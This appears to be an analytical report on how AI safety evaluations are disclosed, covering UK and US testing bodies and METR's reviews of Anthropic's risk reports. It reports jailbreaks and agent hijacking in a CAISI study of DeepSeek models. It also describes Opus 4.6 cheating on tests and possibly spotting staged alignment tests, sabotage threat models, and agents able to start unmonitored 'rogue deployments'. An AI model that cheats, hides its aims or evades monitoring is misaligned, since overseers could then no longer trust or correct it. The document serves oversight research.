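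On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved American organisations. AISI was not among them. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The model was Anthropic's most advanced for hacking and the life sciences, two of the areas AISI most wants to test.

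Anthropic never gave a full public explanation. It declined to comment to the Financial Times, though it had said the week before that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, drawing on a Politico report, says the company's reason was that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". That reason restates the refusal without explaining who set the limit. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to leave AISI out, but they had no confirmation.

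On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners saw the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". Kelly counted it as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, 2026). The request makes the officials' suspicion about Mythos 5.1 quite plausible, but it does not prove that Anthropic was following the same instruction three weeks earlier.

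De Zoete acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI had not had access to the Anthropic model. He added that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", and cited its test of Astra. That was a fair answer, since Astra was then OpenAI's strongest model, but AISI still could not tell the public anything about Mythos 5.1. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reports that when the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter in the Commons, Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security and could also help solve them.

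On the same day, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an outside group that had reviewed the incidents at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A developer can therefore exclude a government institute while giving access to a non-profit. Semafor also reported fears in Britain that the US government would become the only one reviewing the most advanced models.

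Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the Telegraph, write that AISI got its access back after 17 days. By late October, AISI's blog still listed no results for Mythos 5.1.

The public learned of the refusal from the Financial Times. Without that report, AISI's silence about Mythos 5.1 would have looked the same as its silence about any model it had tested and found unremarkable. AISI could easily fix this by publishing a list of the models it asked for, with the dates and the developers' answers. The developer, or the government behind it, would then have to explain any gap in the list.

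### Whether to make testing compulsory

In July 2026 Narayan defended the voluntary system in Parliament but said legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. At the time he could argue that the system was working, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all giving AISI early access. By late September two of the three had been asked by their own government to hold their models back.

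In its report *Guardrails for Growth*, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. It called for a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator with power to require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and block releases. The Society for Computers & Law summarises the report in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

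The committee would keep this regulator separate from AISI, which would supply technical evidence. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable. With this separation, developers may be more candid with researchers, who could not punish them, and the staff who find a problem would not have to defend a decision about what to do with it. The committee lists ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of legal power to obtain models, but the secrecy of test results is not among them. Like the European Commission, a regulator could compel a developer to hand over a model and still tell the public nothing about it.

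Legally compelling developers to cooperate would also have limits, as the September dispute showed. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so a British law covering models on the British market might not have applied to it. A wider law could force a company to choose between a British order and an American one, and the American government can do far more damage to Anthropic or OpenAI than the British government can. A legal duty would help most against a developer that simply preferred not to cooperate, and it would make any refusal public.

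eWEEK notes that a law on testing would have to specify whether it covers the AI agent as well as the model. A model that can only answer questions may be harmless, while the same model with internet access and passwords may not be. AISI's incident happened because its agents had internet access.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should depend less on early access. They want it to help private British testing firms grow, develop shared testing tools such as its open-source evaluation software Inspect, and do more research on verifying what AI developers and agents are doing. This might make AISI harder to sideline, but it would do less for members of the public who want to know what a particular unreleased model can do, because somebody would still have to examine that model.

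The government announced new security measures in October. Muncaster (2026) writes in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that they include "tweaks to legislation", but in mid-November AISI still had no power to compel access. On 30 November Burnham called for international agreement that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. The government has also budgeted another £500 million for projects that include testing advanced AI. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models, but companies can still decline that help.

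## What the US centre tests and what it may say

AISI has published a good deal but has sometimes struggled to get access to models. CAISI, its American counterpart, has the opposite problem. By May 2026, five large American developers had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, but the only reports on such tests in its publications list are from 2024. Since then, most of what it has published about particular models has been about Chinese ones.

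### Five developers sign up

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, and the joint tests with AISI were published the same year. The centre was renamed in June 2025, and the trade publication MeriTalk noted that the new name left out the word "safety". Many expected the centre to start promoting faster AI development, but it kept testing models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

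Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed national security testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a notice from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release and do research with the developers. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and testing can take place in classified settings.

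This is better access than many private auditors get. But the notice leaves out much of what determines how thorough a test can be, such as how many days CAISI has with a model and whether its staff can read the chain of thought, fine-tune the model or interview its developers.

NIST also announced that it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's 2025 strategy. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated terms. The notice doesn't give those terms, so outsiders can't tell whether they changed what CAISI may disclose. It lists the agreements' purposes as sharing information, prompting developers to improve their products voluntarily, and "ensuring a clear understanding in government" of what AI can do, but doesn't include informing the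 public.

CAISI was also losing its directors. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lasted four days in the spring of 2026 before officials reportedly pushed him out. His successor, Chris Fall, approved the May announcement and left within months, which MeriTalk counted as the second change of leadership in three months. The head of NIST is now also acting director of CAISI. A director who publishes an awkward finding about a powerful company must be able to withstand the complaints, and CAISI has not kept a director long enough to show whether one could.

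### More than 40 evaluations

In the May notice, NIST wrote that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that the developers had not yet released, but the public has seen very few of these evaluations. On 4 June 2026, the list of CAISI's publications on NIST's website had four entries that clearly reported tests of particular models: the two joint evaluations from 2024 and two reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

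That suggests the public has seen about one evaluation in ten, but the figure is rough. NIST didn't explain what it counts as one evaluation, and a single report can cover several models. The list is also incomplete, since it omits the notice about the May agreements. Some of its other entries, such as one from 2025 about working with American developers, may include test results that their short summaries don't mention.

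CAISI may have had legitimate reasons for leaving evaluations unpublished. Some of the 40 may have been quick checks of minor updates, and a developer could reasonably object to a report on a model it never sold. But CAISI publishes so little that its silence gives almost no reassurance, even on generous assumptions. Suppose CAISI saw all the evidence, recognised every serious problem and published a tenth of the problems it found, chosen at random. Someone who put the risk of a serious problem at 20% should then lower that estimate only to about 18% on hearing nothing, by the arithmetic used earlier for an intermediary's silence.

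And CAISI does not choose at random. Its published reports since 2024 cover models that the American government had a reason to criticise.

### Why the reports are about Chinese models

CAISI published its first large report under its new name in September 2025, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies.

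The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks. When the testers used a common jailbreak (a way of phrasing a request to get round a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

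These findings are useful to anyone choosing a model. Other parts of the report look more like advocacy. The claim that DeepSeek's models cost more rests on one American model, which was 35% cheaper on average at similar performance, and the summary doesn't compare the costs of the other three American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American models did. That result was to be expected, and the summary reports no similar test for American official narratives.

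Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests covered one Chinese company, so they can't support a verdict on foreign AI in general. In a March 2026 slide presentation, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's areas of focus, including tracking competition with China and shaping the international environment to support adoption of American AI. Readers have good reason to be wary when an office with those priorities reports that a foreign competitor's product is worse.

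The official defence is that the AI Action Plan tells CAISI to publish evaluations of the most advanced Chinese models. A better defence is that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, so many people were using products whose safeguards, on these figures, barely worked. No confidentiality agreement prevented publication, because CAISI could test the models without asking DeepSeek for anything. Sceptics can also download the models and repeat the tests that used public benchmarks.

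CAISI's later reports are harder to dismiss as propaganda because they include findings favourable to Chinese models, which an office that only wanted to tell Americans they were winning would probably have left out. In 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models but was the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that Chinese model roughly level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

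The bigger objection is that the public least needs an intermediary for these models, because anyone with enough computing power can download the weights and study them. Outsiders can't study unreleased models at OpenAI or xAI, and CAISI has published almost nothing about the ones it has seen.

### The pause in June

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on testing the most advanced models. It called for a framework under which developers could voluntarily give the government a model up to 30 days before its wider release. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story, which named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the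 officials. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing the results inside the government.

The administration has not published such an instruction or clearly confirmed it. Asked about the story, a White House spokeswoman told the Journal that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". Two later events make the report more believable. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped releasing its reports. In September, Cairncross's office reportedly asked for new models to be kept from AISI, so it was evidently willing to control who learned about a model and when.

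CAISI still published some research after the reported instruction, so the claim in Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* that it had stopped goes too far. In July it released the GLM-5.2 assessment and a joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. As of 24 November, NIST's list of CAISI's publications also included an entry on GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, and the guide to handling incidents, but no new report devoted to an American model.

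Reports on Chinese models continued, but as of late November those on American models had not resumed. The instruction's effect is hard to judge because CAISI had published hardly anything about American models in the 18 months before it. If the pause was only meant to last until the framework was ready, it should have ended in August.

Some information about American models gets out indirectly. CAISI (2026) and AISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished one of ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two best finished six and seven of ten attempts. The summary doesn't name these American models, whereas AISI had published Claude Mythos Preview's success rate under the model's own name in April.

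The explanations for the reported pause are allegations. The Journal's sources linked it to worries that criminals or hostile states could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also described a dispute in which some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Critics who spoke to the Associated Press worried about deference to the industry. OpenAI's call for a stronger CAISI just before the reported pause is only weak evidence against this last explanation, because a company can want a well-funded government tester without wanting it to publish.

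### A framework for participants only

The administration finished its framework by the 1 August deadline and briefed selected companies on it three days later. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended. The White House decided to share the text only with participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that the framework was expected to set the rules for government access to models before release, including rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and non-disclosure. It was unclear which "trusted partners" would get early access to models, and whether they would include any foreign government. The question of foreign access proved very important to AISI a month later.

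The order makes the scheme voluntary on paper and creates no licensing or clearance requirement. But the June export restrictions on Anthropic's models had already shown that the government could restrict models without one. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He has a point, because a company takes a risk by refusing a voluntary review when the government can take its model off the market.

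If the government examined GPT-5.6 and allowed its release, the public has a small piece of evidence that it presumably found nothing it considered bad enough to block the model. This resembles the bare pass that Lizzeri's certifier sells. Unlike buyers in his model, though, outsiders don't know what standard the government applies, or even whether it would use its power against a favoured company.

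In early September more than two dozen organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent a letter asking the White House to publish the framework. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, lists Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute among the signatories on the right, and Public Citizen and Free Press among the consumer groups. The groups argued that the government has a basic duty to explain how it reviews advanced models, and that leaving smaller and open-source companies uninformed could entrench the largest developers. Companies also worried that firms without a briefing might stay out of the scheme because they knew too little about it.

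The Protect Democracy Project's lawsuit had produced 132 pages of records by mid-September, but officials had blacked out nearly everything in them. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little except the names of two White House technology officials who had taken part in the discussions. Gary Marcus is a persistent critic of the AI industry and of this administration, but the pages are public and anyone can check his description.

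### What secrecy could protect

The June order explicitly makes benchmarking of models' hacking ability classified, and there are good reasons for that. A realistic test of whether a model can break into a power grid may contain real weaknesses in power grids. Foreign intelligence services would like to know which American model is best at hacking and how American agencies have learned to use it. Developers that hand over models without safeguards might also stop doing so if the press published the results.

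All of this supports withholding the questions, and sometimes the scores, at least until the developer has fixed a problem. It is a much weaker reason for hiding the framework. A hacker gains little from reading the rules on which models qualify for review, how long the government may hold them and who decides what happens after a bad result. The European Commission has published detailed rules on access, including how it chooses outside experts. The administration hasn't explained why its rules are more sensitive. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whose work on China and emerging technologies gives him reason to take the security argument seriously, called the decision "baffling". The White House declined to comment to Axios.

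CAISI's publications also weaken the case for withholding every score. Four days before Moonshot AI was due to release Kimi K3's weights, CAISI and AISI announced that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. They should have withheld this finding if disclosing a model's capabilities always helped attackers more than defenders.

The government could answer that it can get an American developer to fix a problem quietly, but can only warn people about a Chinese model that anyone may soon download. That is a reasonable argument for delaying a report on an American model, but it doesn't explain why there is still no report months later, after the developer has had time to fix the problem. AISI published its results on GPT-6 Astra within four weeks of the model's release, even though Britain also has intelligence agencies to consider.

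### The 2024 study that never came out

NIST had already left an AI safety study unpublished. In October 2024 NIST held two days of red-teaming with Humane Intelligence, Rumman Chowdhury's evaluation group, at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. With company representatives present, about 40 researchers looked for weaknesses by attacking Meta's Llama model, an AI modelling platform called Anote, a tool for making video avatars and a security product. They found 139 new ways round the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays an investigation by WIRED.

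Llama, for example, would give information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi or Telugu. Other systems gave away personal data or advice on cyberattacks. The count of 139 methods does not show how dangerous each one was, but such a list would have been very useful to the companies' customers. The participants also tested NIST's framework for managing AI risks and found some of its categories too vaguely defined to use.

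The organisers completed a report, but NIST never published it. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that the cause was resistance to topics related to diversity. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. NIST may also have had a less political reason to be embarrassed, since the study found fault with the agency's own framework.

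If WIRED's sources are right, officials suppressed research without being ordered to, because they guessed their next bosses would dislike it. That would leave no instruction for a journalist or a court to find. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too, which suggests the problem predates the present administration, though this is one person's account.

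National security is a weak excuse for withholding this study. The participants were outside researchers working at a conference, and the companies sent their own people to watch. At most, the organisers needed to give the companies a few weeks to repair the faults. Nine months after the conference, the administration's AI Action Plan called for very similar exercises.

### The Super Intelligence Force

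In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the task force will consult consumers, religious groups and AI companies. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. It answers to the president and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

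The most relevant part of the task force's work is a review of how companies report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the task force will recommend ways to improve the government's response under its existing authority. Staying within that authority would leave CAISI dependent on voluntary agreements. Published accounts of the task force's duties don't include any promise to release CAISI's results or the task force's own report.

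Clayton's appointment could give CAISI more influence. The centre has a tiny budget and no permanent director, and an intelligence chief can get the president's attention. But intelligence agencies do not usually publish what they know. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank in New York, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating AI safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He wants officials to explain such decisions in public.

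CAISI's official duties still include work that it could publish. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official page under the centre's newest name, lists leading "unclassified evaluations" of dangers such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. But the June order classifies the benchmarking of hacking ability, so the most important hacking results may go to whichever agencies do the classified testing. The page also lists guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. A finding that an American model is dangerous could give those governments a reason to regulate it.

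On 3 December the task force met the companies that had signed the White House accord. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim for their board compliance committees to first meet by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). CNA's account of the White House statement mentions no role for CAISI and no duty to publish the auditors' findings.

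The officials also repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". CNA's account of the statement includes no evidence for this. The assessment would be true if the threat were immediate but limited to a few systems, or widespread but a year away, and someone deciding whether a bank should replace its encryption this winter would want to know which.

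## What auditors' published reviews reveal and leave out

METR has told the public more than CAISI has about how an American developer's confidential evidence looked to an outsider. Since October 2025 it has reviewed a series of risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reads confidential material behind each report, asks questions and publishes its opinion. It also describes how it did the review, so readers can often see where it relied on material Anthropic kept private.

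### Five hidden passages

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to commit sabotage, meaning actions the model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered eight ways this could happen, such as planting hidden flaws in code, poisoning the training data of later models and skewing decisions inside governments.

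Anthropic sent METR a draft of its report on 11 February, with its proposed redactions. METR could read the five passages withheld from the public, along with a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. It then asked for clarification on more than two dozen points, some of which took several rounds of messages. Two weeks later, METR showed Anthropic a draft of its review. Anthropic revised its report, and METR updated its review to match.

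METR applied four tests to the redactions:

- Scope: what kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- Justification: does the reason Anthropic gave in public fit what it removed?
- Balance: is the cut a reasonable compromise between Anthropic's legitimate interests and the public's interest in knowing?
- Materiality: does anything hidden bear on a point where METR disagrees with Anthropic?

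Anthropic labelled four of the five redacted passages as intellectual property. METR found that one of these was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic attributed the fifth redaction to public safety, and METR would have also cited operational security. In METR's view, publishing any of the five would have had a downside for Anthropic without adding much to what the public knew about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

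A reader who trusts METR therefore knows something useful about text they cannot see. Materiality is the most important of the four tests, because even a genuine trade secret could change a reader's mind if published.

But the tests apply only to text that Anthropic wrote and then removed. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out facts that it mentioned only in private messages. A company could pass all four tests by never putting awkward facts in its report. There is no sign that Anthropic did this.

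### Agreement, with reservations

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's own misbehaviour was "very low but not negligible". It also found significant problems in Anthropic's reasoning that added real uncertainty but did not overturn the conclusion.

One of METR's two main objections concerned the alignment assessment, Anthropic's tests for whether the model has harmful aims. METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognise many of the staged scenarios as artificial, and thought the results would mean little until Anthropic had investigated how often this happened and how it affected the model's behaviour. Of Anthropic's four central claims, METR said it was uncertain about only one, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful aims from the assessment. METR also had reason for doubt from its own tests, in which it had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs,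 compared with five for the previous model, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

METR also objected that Anthropic had offered very little evidence of what the model could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none believed Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five, and METR worried that they might have felt pressure to change their answers.

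METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, evidence that did not come from Anthropic's report. METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident without that evidence. Relying on it is sensible, but reviewers won't have it for models that only the developer's staff can use, and outsiders most need a reviewer for those models.

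### Objections that readers cannot check

METR marked the places where a private explanation from Anthropic had led it to drop or soften an objection. For example, Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models, and METR wanted to know why before it gave the improvement much weight. Anthropic explained the cause privately, and METR withdrew the objection. Readers learn that METR accepted the explanation, but not what it was.

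METR could sometimes say more. It asked whether the model wrote down its reasoning when it decided to cheat on impossible tasks, and reported Anthropic's answer that the model generally did. It also wanted more information about how Anthropic scanned its training tasks for any that might reward power-seeking. After Anthropic supplied some, METR downgraded this objection from significant to minor and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic's staff had done a basic check of those by hand.

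These private answers did not always help Anthropic. The company told METR that an experiment on how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a secret task unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in Anthropic's other experiments. METR published both conclusions, though a reviewer anxious to please Anthropic could have published only the first.

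Anthropic had the right to veto METR's entire review. METR rephrased one minor point that revealed too much about how Opus 4.6's training differed from Opus 4.5's, and reported that no major conclusion depended on the change. Anthropic let METR announce from the start that it was reviewing the report, which weakened the veto considerably because outsiders would have noticed if no review appeared. Requiring developers to register audits in advance would also let outsiders notice missing reviews.

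METR published its reviews of the February and March drafts of Anthropic's report, and METR (2026) recommends the February review. After Anthropic changed its text, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review and listed them all in an appendix. Someone who saw only the later review would think better of Anthropic's original report than METR did.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

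Anthropic had tried out the arrangement in 2025 with a report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described it as practice for obligations the company might face later. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, an internal review and sample data from its alignment tests. METR also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. METR published the list but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

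METR did disclose that one of the answers had been doubtful. Anthropic had indicated that training put only negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for bad reasoning may learn to leave that reasoning out of what it writes and behave just as badly. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that Anthropic had meant to mislead METR, but the mistake would probably have stayed in the report if METR had accepted the assurance. METR also tried to check the answers against the beliefs of employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published.

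METR's objections to the pilot report fell from 17 minor and six significant to nine minor and three significant, largely because Anthropic addressed them. This made the report better even for people who never read the review. METR gave only the totals for the pilot, but by March 2026 it was listing what it had removed.

The tone changed more in May 2026, when METR reviewed a section of another Anthropic report, about the risk that a model could speed up dangerous developments by doing research on its own. Opus 4.6 had already done too well on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic again relied on its survey of 16 employees, though this time METR had the survey questions.

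METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why Anthropic's survey of 16 employees about Opus 4.6 was poorly designed. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was that the model was unlikely to match an entry-level researcher within three months, and the form defined "unlikely" as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. The survey also began by telling staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had crossed one of its safety thresholds, which METR thought might make them somewhat more likely to answer that it had not.

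Anthropic had also miscounted. One of the five employees it contacted again never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR had repeated in its March review that all five changed their answers, and it learned of the error only when Anthropic sent it more detail about those conversations. By then METR had seen summaries of the conversations and no longer had reason to suspect strong pressure on the five.

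METR (2026) concluded that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had reported Opus 4.6 automating research in an important field. A reader told only that an independent reviewer had endorsed Anthropic's conclusion would miss the most important part of the review, which is that the endorsement depended on this additional evidence.

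Anthropic redacted nothing in that section or in METR's review of it, but a report with no redactions can still be less open than one with several. The section relied heavily on material that Anthropic had not published, including the survey itself, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published it.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, was 186 pages long. The company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026). rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with less confidence, because its best tests no longer challenged the models. METR reviewed both parts in the autumn. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the October review of the misalignment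 section questioned the method and agreed that the risk was low. METR's earlier reviews could be summed up in much the same way.

In March the hidden passages had barely mattered to METR's conclusions, but by November what Anthropic withheld was leaving the public with the wrong impression. In its November review of the research section, METR compared the public version with a private one and with other unpublished data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This may be the most useful finding in the series, since only someone who had seen the private material could have made it, and readers can use it to judge in which direction to correct Anthropic's account.

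### Four developers in one report

In May, METR extended its work beyond Anthropic with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared confidential information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which confidential facts METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

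METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring.

The report gave readers a judgement about models they could not use, at four competing companies that could not block its publication. METR also warned that it expected the agents' ability to sustain such a deployment to grow substantially within months. That warning looked much less speculative in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

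METR was frank about the weaknesses of the arrangement. A company could leave silently at any point before it approved the release of confidential information. Those that stayed could redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced the terms and some smaller decisions.

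The last omission probably sounds worse than it was, since any careful writer drops claims they can't defend. But readers can't tell whether METR held flattering claims to the same standard. The loose rule on redactions is a bigger step back from the March review, in which Anthropic marked every cut and METR commented on them. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Yet the companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, without any note in the text.

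Letting developers leave silently can also distort the overall picture. Suppose 20 of 100 developers have a serious gap in their monitoring, and half of those 20 leave once METR finds it. The published report would then cover 90 developers, and only ten of them, or 11%, would have the gap. With as few developers as there are in reality, one departure could change the picture much more. There is no evidence that any company left. But xAI, which has given METR access to its models for other work, according to METR's *Featured Research*, is not among the four developers in the published report, and readers couldn't tell whether it had never joined or had withdrawn halfway.

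Nearly all these terms tend to make the companies look better than they are. The alarming half of METR's conclusion is therefore easier to believe, because METR reached it despite them. The reassuring half, that agents could not have made a rogue deployment highly robust, deserves more caution, because a company whose agents could have done so would have had a strong reason to withdraw before publication.

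### Checking an argument and building one

When METR reviews one of Anthropic's reports, Anthropic has already chosen the question, broken it into claims and selected most of the evidence. METR has still found weak steps in the reasoning, and Anthropic corrected several of them. METR also noticed that the 2026 report left out an assumption stated in the 2025 report, that no other major developer was using Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards. It wanted the assumption restored because one part of Anthropic's argument would be much weaker without it.

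A review is much less likely to find a problem that the developer has missed. In August, according to rud.is, Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. METR had not reviewed the February report's sections on those weapons, but reading them would probably not have helped, because Anthropic could not write about a gap it did not know existed. Testing the classifiers might have revealed it.

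To build an independent argument, an auditor has to choose the question and collect the evidence needed to answer it, including evidence the developer would not have thought to offer. METR came closest to this in its other November report, on the pace of research at Anthropic. It requested data on topics ranging from computing power to the number of research staff, received most of it, and interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics for the same reason.

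METR could weigh this evidence as it liked. Employees had estimated in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because they had answered with little thought. It relied more on test scores, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this figure was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published in a system card because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR was also confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that Anthropic's own use of AI accounted for about 80% of it.

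Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR submitted about 100 pages and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. He thinks METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish, and he may be right. But Infobae reports that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence, so the missing pages might equally leave a reader more confused. METR admitted that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

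The more independent investigation therefore gave outsiders less to check. METR's objections to the staff survey concern claims Anthropic had published, and anyone can see why a survey proves little if its most reassuring answer is "below 50%", but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check whether the 80% estimate is fair.

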